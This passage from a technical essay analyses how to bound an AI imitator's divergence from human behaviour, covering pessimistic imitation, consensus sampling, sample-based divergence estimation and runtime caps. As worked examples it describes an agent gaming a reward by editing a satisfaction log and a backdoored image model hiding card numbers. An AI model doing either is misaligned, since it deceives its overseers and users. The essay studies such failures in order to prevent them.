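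This is plausible, but it rests on a guess about people's behaviour. It is also weaker for the agents with 10 nats, which weren't always silent. If an agent fell into the pattern in only half of its conversations, p would have to be below about one in two billion for that pattern alone to put the agent more than 10 nats from people.

The experiment supports the claim that a good predictor gives too much probability to some simple, inhuman behaviour, and that an optimiser can find it. Several other parts of the argument remain untested. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian model, although its training has the same objective. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a lot of reward, so the runs don't show that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. The agents didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and the worst result was a rude teacher. All the runs used reverse KL, so they don't show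 whether a cap or a Rényi limit would have prevented the silence.

### A reference that never exceeds the human

Theorem 1 works because m is an average. If one plausible candidate predicts that the human will seize control, the average gives that behaviour some probability. The remedy is to use the minimum of the candidates' probabilities instead, as Cohen and colleagues did for their "pessimistic" imitator, which asks for help.

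Let m_low be the resulting reference. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible candidates, m_low(x) ≤ h(x) for every outcome. The ratio π/m_low is then at least as large as π/h, so

KL(π‖h) ≤ KL(π‖m_low).

Any policy within 0.01 nats of m_low is therefore within 0.01 nats of the human. Cohen and colleagues prove this for reverse KL, and the same comparison of ratios extends it to caps and to every Rényi order above 1. In the weak triangle inequality, m_low has a cap of 1 against h, so the extra term is log 1 = 0. The argument doesn't cover forward KL because forward KL uses the inverse ratio.

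Their slogan for the new rule is "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The ordinary Bayesian reference excludes only what the person is known never to do, while the pessimistic one also excludes anything the person might never do, given the records.

The drawback comes from the leftover probability θ, the amount by which m_low's total falls short of 1. A policy that always acts is at least log[1/(1 − θ)] nats from m_low. In the earlier example with two models of the customer-service worker, θ was 5.1%, so such a policy is at least 0.052 nats away. Under a limit of 0.01, the agent must therefore decline some decisions and ask a person. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving interrupted runs a utility of zero, which encourages the agent to act whenever the limit allows.

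The agent will probably need help most often in unfamiliar situations, because the candidates disagree there. This is safe if a person can answer in time, but a skidding car can't wait for advice. The rule also excludes unusual methods that would work well. Cohen and colleagues accept this and claim only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute m_low for a realistic set of candidates. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran no experiments on it, and they hope for a major industry effort to approximate it. Taking the minimum over several trained networks might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

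Such an argument may be hard to find, because each network is a kind of average. If every network gives some simple, inhuman behaviour a probability of one in 20,000 in an unfamiliar situation, the minimum across the networks is also one in 20,000. The pessimistic imitator avoids this by taking the minimum over individual hypotheses about the human, including the true one.

### Taking the minimum over several models

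No tractable version of the full pessimistic imitator seems to have appeared since. The closest relative comes from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, who combine k existing models without knowing which of them are safe. The designer chooses a number s of models to rely on and a number of rounds R. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output y from it. It accepts y with probability

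(average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y).

If no round produces an accepted output, the algorithm abstains.

With s = 1 and R = 1, each output appears with exactly the lowest probability any model gives it, as in the pessimistic imitator. Unlike that imitator, the algorithm uses a fixed list of models and needs only to draw samples and look up probabilities.

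In general, the chance of accepting y in a given round is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to y, which is at most y's average probability under any s of the models. Summed over R rounds, the probability of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times its average under the s safest models. If those s models each satisfy a cap of c against the human, the combined system satisfies a cap of R·c. A flaw shared by all the models remains in the combined system. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, since the same jailbreak often works on many models.

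The algorithm can abstain very often. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the permitted risk to 44 times that of the safe models. For long texts, the overlap may shrink exponentially with length, even between harmless models. The method is better suited to short answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

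Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would have released a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in 30 trials, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. This was an easy case, because the malicious source assigned its own image a probability of 1, which made the image stand out. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, and they leave extending it to agents that act repeatedly as an open question.

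A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reduces abstention. In one version, the algorithm keeps the outputs it rejects and, if every round fails, tosses a coin to decide whether to release one of them or abstain. This can break the original guarantee. Suppose one of three models always produces a malicious output that the other two never produce. With s = 2 and a single round, consensus sampling never releases that output. The modified algorithm draws and rejects it a third of the time, then releases it after half of those rejections, for an overall release rate of one in six.

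## Which divergences can be estimated from samples?

A developer who limits a divergence also has to check that the imitator stays within the limit. If the reference is a human model m, software can calculate both π(x) and m(x) for any outcome x. If the reference is people themselves, the developer has only records of what they did, which show that an outcome happened but not how probable it was. How much that matters depends on the divergence.

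### Forward KL and the entropy gap

Forward KL is the easiest to limit from records alone. The developer keeps some records out of training and averages the imitator's log loss, −log π(x), over them. With enough records, the average approaches

KL(h‖π) + H(h),

where H(h) = −Σ h(x) log h(x) is the entropy of human behaviour, or the loss of a perfect copy. For actions chosen from a list, entropy is never negative, so the log loss is an upper bound on forward KL. (For continuous quantities such as steering angles, entropy can be negative and the bound fails.)

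The bound is loose by the entropy H(h), which the developer doesn't know. The customer-service worker, who answers 90% of the time and nearly always passes the case on otherwise, has an entropy of 0.325 nats. An imitator with a log loss of 0.335 nats therefore has a forward KL of only 0.01 nats, but from the loss alone the developer can conclude only that it is at most 0.335. Log loss is better for comparing two imitators, because the entropy cancels when we subtract one loss from the other.

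The developer could tighten the upper bound on forward KL by subtracting a lower bound on the entropy. This works for a worker with three options but fails for whole e-mails. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, a high-confidence lower bound on entropy from N samples can reach only about 2·log N plus a constant, so the sample size must grow exponentially with the bound. A million e-mails with no repeats could come from a pool of a few trillion or from an endless variety, and the sample would look the same. If people's e-mails have an entropy of 300 nats, a million of them would establish a lower bound of only about 30, so the upper bound on forward KL would stay near 270 nats even for a perfect copy.

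### Total variation and the number of outcomes

Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance*, work out how many samples are needed to estimate Σ|π(x) − h(x)|, which is twice the total variation. With S possible outcomes, no method is reliable in the worst case unless the number of samples n is well above S/log S. The best method's error is then about √(S/(n log n)), while comparing observed frequencies directly gives an error of about √(S/n).

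For a choice among 50,000 words, estimating total variation to within 0.01 takes roughly eight million samples with the best method and 125 million with the simple one, ignoring constant factors. The samples must all come from the same history, but most histories longer than a few words occur only once in any set of records. Treating whole texts as outcomes is no better, because there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 words.

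Estimation is easier if the imitator concentrates on a few options. When the developer can calculate π, the simple method's error is about Σ min{π(x), √(π(x)/n)}. With a million human samples, the error is about 0.22 if π is uniform over 50,000 words, but only about 0.02 if π spreads 99% of its probability evenly over 100 of them.

Divergences are harder to estimate when actions are continuous. Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues note in *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (2019) that the error of an estimate made only from n samples in d dimensions can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), unless the distributions are sufficiently smooth. At that rate, halving the error for a robot arm with ten motor torques takes about a thousand times as many samples.

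An error of 0.01 is also far too large for rare acts. Keeping a one-in-a-million act within twice the human rate requires a total variation limit of one in a million. Estimating the frequency of even one common action to that precision takes on the order of 10^12 samples.

### Reverse KL needs human probabilities

Estimating reverse KL requires the human's probability of everything the imitator does, including acts that may never appear in the human's records. Suppose the imitator commits some act half the time. One person commits it once in two million cases, and another commits it with probability exp(−1,000,000). A million records of the first person contain no example 61% of the time, and a million records of the second practically never contain one. Yet the reverse KL is 6.6 nats for the first person and about 500,000 nats for the second.

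*Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) uses pairs like this to prove that every estimator has infinite worst-case error, however many samples it uses. The imitator is the same in both cases, so being able to calculate π doesn't help.

Putting observed frequencies into the formula gives an infinite estimate whenever the imitator does something missing from the human records. Bu and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to every human count. In the example, with empty records and a constant of 1, the estimate is 6.2 nats for either person. It reflects the added constant and the number of records, and does not depend on which person produced them.

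Estimating the reverse KL becomes possible if no ratio π(x)/h(x) exceeds a known cap c. With k possible outcomes, Bu and colleagues show that the worst-case error vanishes only with far more than k/log k samples from the imitator and k·c/log k from the human. For 50,000 words and a cap of 1,000, these thresholds are about 4,600 and 4.6 million samples. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives the same thresholds. But a developer who could justify the cap would already know that the imitator is at most c times as likely as the human to take any rare act, and so would have less need for the reverse KL.

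### Max-divergence and zero counts

Suppose n human records contain no example of an event E. If h(E) were 3/n, this would happen about 5% of the time, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to exp(−3). It would happen more often if h(E) were smaller. So with 95% confidence, h(E) is between 0 and 3/n. The ratio π(E)/h(E) is then at least π(E)·n/3, but it has no upper limit.

*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. For any precision and confidence we require, every estimator of max-divergence fails on some pair of distributions. This holds even with only two possible outcomes, and even if the estimator determines when to stop sampling. The paper extends the result to Rényi divergence.

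### Certifying a cap of 10 on one act

To put an upper limit on the ratio, we need a lower limit on h(E), which we can get only from actual occurrences of E. Suppose people delete a customer's backups in one case in a million, and a developer wants 95% confidence that the imitator is at most ten times as likely to do it.

If the developer knows that the imitator's rate is also one in a million, they have to show from the records that people's rate is above one in ten million. If people's rate were one in ten million, 3.5 million records would contain two or more deletions just under 5% of the time, so finding two is enough. If people's true rate is one in a million, that many records will contain at least two deletions 86% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for imitators closer to the cap.

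| Imitator's rate per million | Human records | Deletions required | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 million | 2 | 86% |
| 2 | 6.8 million | 4 | 91% |
| 5 | 20 million | 16 | 84% |

A worker who handles 50 cases a day would need about 280 years to produce 3.5 million records. A one-in-a-billion act requires a thousand times as many records. If the developer also has to estimate the imitator's rate by counting, an imitator that matches people has about an 85% chance of passing with five million samples from the imitator and five million from people.

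Putting an upper bound on the imitator's own rate takes far fewer samples. If it completes 300,000 trial cases without a deletion, we can be 95% confident that its probability of deleting is below one in 100,000. This confirms the cap only if we know from another source, such as industry incident statistics, that people's rate is at least one in a million.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent and come from the circumstances where the imitator will work. They also cover only one act, named in advance, whereas max-divergence requires the cap to hold for every act.

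### What stronger assumptions allow

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, show the difficulty in another way. A useful test must accept a perfect copy of the human and reject any imitator that clearly breaks the cap, so it must tell the two apart. Suppose an imitator raises the probability of an act from one in a billion to one in a million. It breaks every cap below 1,000, but 10,000 samples of its behaviour have only a 1% chance of including the act.

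The cap is provably testable if every outcome has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is one in a million, confirming log c to within 0.1 still takes on the order of 100 million samples or more. The assumption also excludes the acts of most concern, which people may commit far less often than one time in a million.

Gorla and colleagues assume smoothness to handle continuous actions. Their estimator divides the range of possible values into intervals, counts samples from both distributions in each, and returns the largest log-ratio. It has a proven error bound, but the smoothness condition implies that no value can be twice as likely as the average. A bell curve with a standard deviation of half the width of the range fails this condition. Human steering would probably fail it too, because it consists of many small corrections and very few sharp swerves.

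Estimating approximate max-divergence requires no such assumption. Gilbert and McMillan estimate its additive allowance δ by using observed frequencies as the probabilities in the sum of max{0, π(x) − c·h(x)}. For S outcomes and an error of α, the number of samples their method uses is proportional to S·(1 + c²)/α². With ten possible actions, a cap c of 10 and an error of 0.01, it uses about 40 million samples. They prove that at least about 1/α² samples are necessary in the worst case, so confirming a δ of 10^-8 could take 10^16. Practical sample sizes can therefore confirm only values of δ that are too large to protect against rare disasters.

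### Tests that can only reveal a problem

A developer can train a classifier to tell human records from the imitator's. On an equal mixture of the two, the lowest possible error rate is ½ − ½·TV(π, h). If a classifier is wrong on 45% of fresh examples, total variation is therefore at least 0.10, apart from sampling error. An error rate of 50% doesn't show that total variation is small, because a better classifier might exist.

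Variational estimators do the same for KL. For any function T of the outcome,

KL(π‖h) ≥ (average of T under π) − log(average of exp(T) under h),

with equality when T is log(π/h). A neural network searches for the T that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. If the search misses a rare act with a huge ratio, the estimate is too low.

The number of samples also limits how large a divergence such methods can demonstrate. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) considers lower bounds on KL that hold with high confidence for all distributions. With n samples from each distribution, such a bound will almost never exceed log n. For example, if an imitator always commits an act that is missing from a million human records, people might still commit it three times in a million, and the reverse KL would then be only 12.7 nats.

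This limit applies to Cohen and colleagues' estimate that their silent teacher was probably more than 10 nats from real teachers. Showing this from conversations alone, without assumptions about how teachers behave, would take at least about 22,000 real conversations and as many from the agent.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the limit to mutual information defined with other f-divergences. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The largest demonstrable value is f(M)/M + (1 − 1/M)·f(0), where M grows with the square of the sample size. For KL this is log M. For total variation it is 1 − 1/M, which is so close to the maximum of 1 that the limit hardly matters.

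Privacy audits are one-sided in the same way. An auditor runs a supposedly private system on two databases that differ in one person's record and compares the outputs. Gorla and colleagues explain that the ratio for one pair gives a lower bound on the system's ε, the logarithm of its cap, and may disprove the provider's claim. Trying more pairs can raise the lower bound, but the auditor may still miss the worst pair unless they cover every pair or assume some smoothness. Red-teaming an imitator, by searching for situations where it does things people wouldn't, has the same limitation.

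### When the reference is a model

With a computable reference, estimation is much easier. The developer draws outcomes x₁ to x_n from the imitator and averages log[π(x)/m(x)]. This average is correct in expectation, and the number of possible outcomes doesn't affect it directly. For higher orders, jessicata uses

D_a(π‖m) ≈ [1/(a − 1)] · log[(1/n) Σ (π(x_i)/m(x_i))^(a−1)].

The estimate can still miss rare acts. In the earlier example, where the imitator raises an act's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and m is the reference, a thousand samples have a 37% chance of missing the act. The estimated reverse KL is then −0.001 nats, although the true value is 0.0059. With about 140,000 samples, the typical error falls to a tenth of the true value.

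When the possible actions can be listed, a developer can reduce this error by calculating the divergence exactly at each step. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so software can compare all 50,000 probabilities with the reference's and also find the largest ratio. The developer then needs to sample only the histories, but a larger ratio can still occur after an unsampled history.

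The calculation is harder for a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, because the probability of an act is then a sum over every possible piece of reasoning. Rubenstein and colleagues study a similar problem in systems with hidden variables. Applied here, their method would sample N pieces of reasoning, average each act's probability over them, and measure the divergence of that average from m. The expected result is never below the true divergence, which is the safer direction for an error, and it gets closer as N grows.

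### Why high orders are unreliable

At high Rényi orders, a few extreme probability ratios can determine the whole estimate. The odd closing phrase, which the imitator uses once in a billion e-mails and people use once in a trillion, contributes 4.6 nats at order 10. A sample of a million of the imitator's e-mails has a 99.9% chance of not containing the phrase, in which case the estimate is close to zero. If the phrase appears once, the estimate jumps to 5.4 nats.

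An upper limit on the log-ratio helps far more in estimating reverse KL than in estimating the higher-order Rényi divergences. Suppose the log-ratio can't exceed 100 nats, and none of a million samples from the imitator has one above 1. With 95% confidence, the imitator produces outcomes with a log-ratio above 1 at most three times in a million, so they add at most 0.0003 nats to reverse KL. But those outcomes could still make the order-2 divergence as large as 87 nats and max-divergence as large as 100. The largest log-ratio in the sample is only a lower bound on max-divergence, however many samples the developer draws.

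Sometimes the developer doesn't want to run the imitator because it may be dangerous. Importance weighting can instead estimate its behaviour by drawing outcomes from m and weighting each by π(x)/m(x). In the one-in-a-million example, the imitator's true probability of the act is 0.1%. But 10,000 samples from m miss the act 99% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. If the act appears once in the sample, its weight of 1,000 raises the estimate to 10%.

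*Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025) studies how much of this error is avoidable. If the Rényi divergence of order 2 is finite, the error bound for plain weighting grows as 1/√δ, where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Reducing δ from 1% to one in a million therefore makes the bound 100 times wider. If the weights are pulled towards 1 and the sample is large enough, the bound needs to be only about 1.7 times wider. No estimator can do fundamentally better in the worst case, and even this optimal error grows with the divergence between the two distributions.

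### Checking the model against people

Even an accurate estimate of the divergence between the imitator and m doesn't measure the distance from m to the people it represents. van der Hoeven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, finds how closely one can learn a distribution over K outcomes from n samples. Apart from a very slowly growing factor, the best achievable KL error is about (K + log K·log(1/δ))/n, where δ is the probability of a worse result. The rate for squared total variation is the same but without the factor of log K.

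That extra factor disappears if every outcome has a probability of at least roughly log(K/δ)/n, so it is the outcomes rarer than this that make KL harder to learn. For 50,000 words, a million samples and 99% confidence, the threshold is about 15 in a million, ignoring constants.

A chained bound needs a cap on m(x)/h(x), but the records can't provide one for acts they don't contain. If the model gives an act a probability of one in a million and the act never appears in a million records, the records are consistent with a ratio of one and with a ratio of a trillion.

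## Which divergences can be enforced in training or at sampling time?

A developer can try to reduce a divergence in three ways. Training can minimise it as a loss, which makes it smaller but sets no maximum. Training can also include it as a penalty, but the system will then diverge further whenever the reward for doing so is large enough. Finally, software can calculate the system's probabilities while it runs and adjust them to stay within a limit. Only the third method enforces a limit whatever the system has learned. It requires a reference whose probabilities software can calculate, so it can limit divergence from a human model m but not from people themselves.

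### Guarantees for behaviour cloning

Ordinary imitation training, also called behaviour cloning, minimises forward KL as a loss. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove what this achieves if the recorded runs are independent and the demonstrator's exact policy is one of a finite number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the candidate that makes the n recorded runs most probable satisfies

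H² ≤ log(number of candidates/δ′) / n,

where H is the Hellinger distance. This is the horizon-free bound discussed earlier, with its constant filled in. (Their definition of H² omits the factor ½, so their bound is twice as large.)

Minimising forward KL leads to a guarantee on Hellinger distance rather than on forward KL itself. Foster and colleagues point out that Hellinger distance is easier to control because log loss can be unbounded. For example, suppose people do something in one run in a million, and one candidate never does it but otherwise matches them. Ten thousand records have a 99% chance of containing no example. If they contain none, the candidate fits them slightly better than the true policy does, so training selects it over the true policy. Its forward KL is infinite, but its H² is only 0.0000005.

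*Demonstration-Regularized RL* obtains a guarantee in forward KL itself by giving every action a minimum probability. For S situations, A actions and n independent recorded runs of t steps each, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

KL(h‖π) ≤ [6SAt · log(2e⁴n) · log(12tn²/δ′) + 18At] / n.

With one situation, five actions, one step per run and a million records, this gives 0.019 nats at 99% confidence. Within that limit, an act that people never commit could still happen 1.9% of the time. The method itself does much better here, because its add-one formula gives such an act a probability of about one in a million.

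### How strongly each measure corrects a mistake

A neural network usually gives each action a score, which a softmax converts into a probability. Training changes each score in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to it. For forward KL, the derivative is π(x) − h(x). For reverse KL, it is π(x)·[log(π(x)/h(x)) − KL(π‖h)]. For Rényi divergence of order a, it is

[a/(a − 1)] · [w(x) − π(x)],

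where w(x) is the share of the sum Σ π^a h^(1−a) that comes from x.

The table gives the size of the derivative for two mistakes. In the first, people do something one time in a million and the imitator does it one time in a thousand. In the second, people do something one time in a hundred and the imitator does it one time in a million.

| Measure | Push against the added act | Push to restore the omitted act |
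|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.0010 | 0.010 |
| Total variation | 0.0010 | 0.000001 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0069 | 0.000009 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.0 | 0.000002 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 1.1 | 0.000001 |

Forward KL is the only measure here that quickly restores an action that people take but the imitator has stopped taking. It is also the easiest to train with, because it needs only an estimate of h(x), which is the share of records in which people took action x. It only weakly discourages a rare harmful act, because the strength of the correction depends on the difference between the imitator's and the human's probabilities, not their ratio.

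Total variation gives a similarly weak gradient against the rare act, and it works badly as a training loss for other reasons too. Its derivative depends on whether π(x) is above or below h(x), which we can't tell from a single record. The gradient doesn't shrink as the two probabilities approach each other, so training tends to overshoot. If two distributions over long texts barely overlap, total variation stays close to 1 whichever way the scores move, which gives training almost no direction.

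Training with a high-order Rényi divergence strongly discourages the added act if the derivative is exact, but estimates from samples are erratic. A batch of 100 imitator actions has a 90% chance of missing the one-in-a-thousand act, in which case the update does nothing to discourage it. When the act does appear, it supplies nearly the whole update at order 10. The odd but harmless closing phrase from earlier would also dominate the exact derivative at order 10, so training would concentrate on that phrase.

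### Training on reverse KL

Computing reverse KL requires h(x), the human's probability of each action x the imitator takes. Adversarial imitation estimates it with a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell human actions from the imitator's. With equal numbers of each, the best classifier gives odds of π(x)/h(x) that x came from the imitator, where π(x) is the imitator's probability of x, so the logarithm of these odds can serve as the penalty for x.

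This works for common actions. For an action missing from the human records, the best-fitting odds are infinite, as with count-based estimates. A real classifier gives finite odds, but these depend on how it generalises from other examples and are weak evidence of how often people take that action.

A human model m removes the need for a discriminator. In on-policy distillation, the imitator writes its own text and m supplies a probability for every possible token, so software can calculate reverse KL exactly at each step. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses the same quantity. The agent maximises

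(average reward) − β·KL(π‖m),

where β is the price of each nat. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* studies this recipe with a behaviour-cloned policy as m. It proves that more demonstrations reduce the number of further trials the agent needs, which is a result about learning speed and not about safety.

### What a penalty fails to limit

The best policy under this penalty has the same form as under a reverse KL limit, with each action's probability proportional to m(x)·exp(r(x)/β). But β stays fixed at the value the developer chose, whereas under a limit it rises when the reward for a rare act rises.

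In the customer-service example, with the worker's own distribution as m, a penalty with β = 0.183 gives the same policy as a limit of 0.01 nats. Under either, the agent edits the satisfaction log about nine times in a million cases. The table shows what happens if a flaw raises the reward for editing while β stays the same.

| Reward for editing the log | How often the agent edits it |
|---|---|
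| 1 | 9 in a million |
| 2 | 0.22% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |

With a hard limit of 0.01 nats, no reward could raise the rate above 0.16%.

A higher β would restrain the agent, but the agent would also learn less. To keep editing below 0.1% when an edit earns 10, β has to be about 1.4. The agent then learns almost nothing, answering 90.6% of customers compared with the worker's 90%. Cohen and colleagues had the same problem with their silent teacher, so they replaced the penalty with a total budget.

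A developer can also adjust β during training until the measured divergence meets a target. This prevents the collapse shown in the table, but the target applies to a sample estimate of the average divergence over training prompts, and the divergence on a single prompt can far exceed it. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note that developers usually tune both budgets and penalty weights by trial and error, although they want to control the risk.

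### A cap that holds by construction

Software can impose a cap against m without retraining the imitator:

1. Draw an output x from the imitator.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, c·m(x)/π(x)).
3. If it fails, discard it and output a fresh draw from m.

To see why this works, consider the two ways in which x can be the final output. The imitator can draw x and the test can accept it, which has probability

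π(x) · min(1, c·m(x)/π(x)) = min(π(x), c·m(x)) ≤ c·m(x).

Or the test can reject whatever the imitator drew, with probability ρ, and m can then produce x. This has probability ρ·m(x). Adding the two gives

final probability of x ≤ (c + ρ)·m(x) ≤ (c + 1)·m(x),

since ρ is at most 1. Summing over outputs extends the cap to every event. The rejection probability ρ is Σ max{0, π(x) − c·m(x)}, the same sum that gives the smallest δ in approximate max-divergence. Here it measures how often the software has to step in.

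Suppose m matches the customer-service worker, reward training has produced an imitator that edits the log in 1% of cases, and c is 9.

| Action | Imitator | Model m | Chance of acceptance | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 95% | 90% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Pass the case on | 4% | just under 10% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Edit the log | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.09% | 0.0009% |

Log-editing falls from one case in a hundred to about nine in a million, and the other actions hardly change. The cap would hold for any imitator. Even if this imitator always proposed editing the log, the software would reject nearly every proposal and let m act instead, so the rate would still be just under ten in a million.

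A designer can remove the extra 1 by drawing the replacement in proportion to max{0, m(x) − π(x)/c}, for c of at least 1, instead of from m. Wherever π(x) is below the cap c·m(x), this adds only a fraction ρ/(c − 1 + ρ) of the gap between them, so the total never exceeds the cap.

Developers already use a similar test in speculative decoding, which speeds up a large language model by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together. The small model is π, the large one is m, and c is 1. With the replacement rule just described, the output follows m exactly, and *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) explains that the average chance of acceptance is 1 − TV(π, m). *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) also describes a lenient version with a higher c. With c = 10, no token is more than ten times as likely as under the large model, so extremely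 rare tokens stay rare. In one example, raising c from 1 to 10 increases the speed-up from 2.5 times to 5 times.

The cap depends on the software using the probabilities the imitator samples from, after any truncation or change of temperature. These are hard to calculate for a model that reasons before acting. The cap also doesn't apply if someone runs the model without the software.

### Redrawing from the imitator

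Vyas and colleagues use the same acceptance test in one of their copyright filters, but after a rejection they draw from the original model again. If each draw is accepted with probability ν, the filter needs 1/ν draws on average, and they prove a cap of c/ν on the probability ratio.

Retrying after each rejection is nearly as good as falling back on m when rejections are rare, but when they are common, the cap can become useless. An imitator that always tries to edit the log would be rejected about 111,000 times on average before succeeding, because it never proposes anything else. A safety filter should therefore fall back on m or limit the number of attempts.

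### Capping tokens or whole outputs

The test can apply to each token or to a finished text, and the two give very different protection. Suppose a command to delete backups consists of six tokens, and m gives each one a probability of 10% after the ones before it, so the whole command has a probability of one in a million. A cap of 10 on each token lets the imitator issue the command every time, while a cap of 10 on the whole output lets it do so once in 100,000 times.

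Whole-output caps become harder to enforce as texts get longer, because small differences add up. Suppose the imitator is 0.01 nats of reverse KL from m at each token, and the log-ratio of the finished text is roughly normally distributed. With c = 10, the test accepts about 72% of 200-token texts but only 0.5% of 2,000-token texts. If the software replaces rejected texts with samples from m, nearly all 2,000-token outputs come from m. If it instead redraws from the imitator until a text is accepted, it needs about 210 attempts per 2,000-token text, and the guaranteed cap rises from 10 to about 2,100.

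With agents, software has to check each action before the agent carries it out, because rejecting the run afterwards wouldn't restore deleted backups.

The software can keep a whole run within the cap c by tracking R, the likelihood ratio of everything the agent has done so far. At each step, it caps the next action's ratio at c/R, then multiplies R by the ratio of the action taken, so R never exceeds c. But if R reaches c early, the agent has to follow m exactly for the rest of the run.

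### Limits without rejected samples

When software can list all the options, it can calculate a capped distribution directly. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do this to stop language models from copying books. They combine a "risky" model, which may have memorised protected text, with a "safe" one trained on openly licensed text, which serves as m. For each token, they choose the distribution closest to the risky model that stays within k nats of the safe one. With max-divergence, the result is

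min( C·risky(x), e^k·safe(x) ),

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. With reverse KL, it is a weighted geometric mean of the two models.

Finding the best distribution over whole texts would require searching an exponentially large space, so He and colleagues divide a total budget among the tokens. Tokens on which the models agree use little of the budget, and the unused part carries over to later tokens. He and colleagues also found that copying tends to start early, so they reduce the initial budget when the prompt looks memorised.

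Their main experiments used the reverse KL version. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the risky model alone. They looked for settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models. With the best of these settings, web searches supported 53% of the factual claims, against 9% for the safe model and 44% for the best rival method. The max-divergence version gave a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy.

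In tests by He and colleagues, copying fell much further than the formal guarantee requires. They tried budgets of 0.1 to 20 nats per token on texts of up to 200 tokens, which is 20 to 4,000 nats in total for a 200-token text. Suppose the safe model would reproduce a 200-token passage with probability e^−600, or 3 nats per token. A total reverse KL budget of 20 nats limits the chance of copying it to 3.4%, while a max-divergence cap of 20 nats limits it to e^−580. He and colleagues prefer KL because copyright disputes usually depend on overall similarity rather than on a single high-probability token. For an act that must not happen even once, the cap seems clearly better.

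### Choosing the cap from a tolerated risk

Prinster and colleagues derive the cap from data, using a rate of harm that the developer specifies as acceptable. They start with a safe policy whose probabilities they can calculate and records showing which of its actions broke a rule. They apply importance weighting to these records to estimate how often the new policy would break the rule. They begin with a strict cap and loosen it while the estimate, plus a safety margin, stays within the acceptable rate. They then enforce the chosen cap by rejection sampling.

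For losses with a known maximum, they prove that the expected loss stays within the tolerance, up to a correction for how sensitive the chosen cap is to individual records. They tested the approach on tasks that included answering medical questions and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit on risk sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't be made.

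The method works best for harms common enough to appear in the records. Its safety margin allows for the possibility that the next case is a violation, so with 1,000 records it can't support a tolerance much below one in 1,000. For one-in-a-million disasters, the developer still has to choose the cap on other grounds.

### Close to what?

Every limit that software enforces at runtime is measured against the reference model m, so it is too loose for any act that is more likely under m than among people. He et al. acknowledge a similar weakness in their reference, the safe model, which may reproduce some famous quotations because they also appear in openly licensed text.

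Training directly on people's records avoids this dependence on m, but it controls only an average over the situations in those records. An imitator can fail badly in a rare situation while barely raising that average, as in the earlier emergency-stop example.
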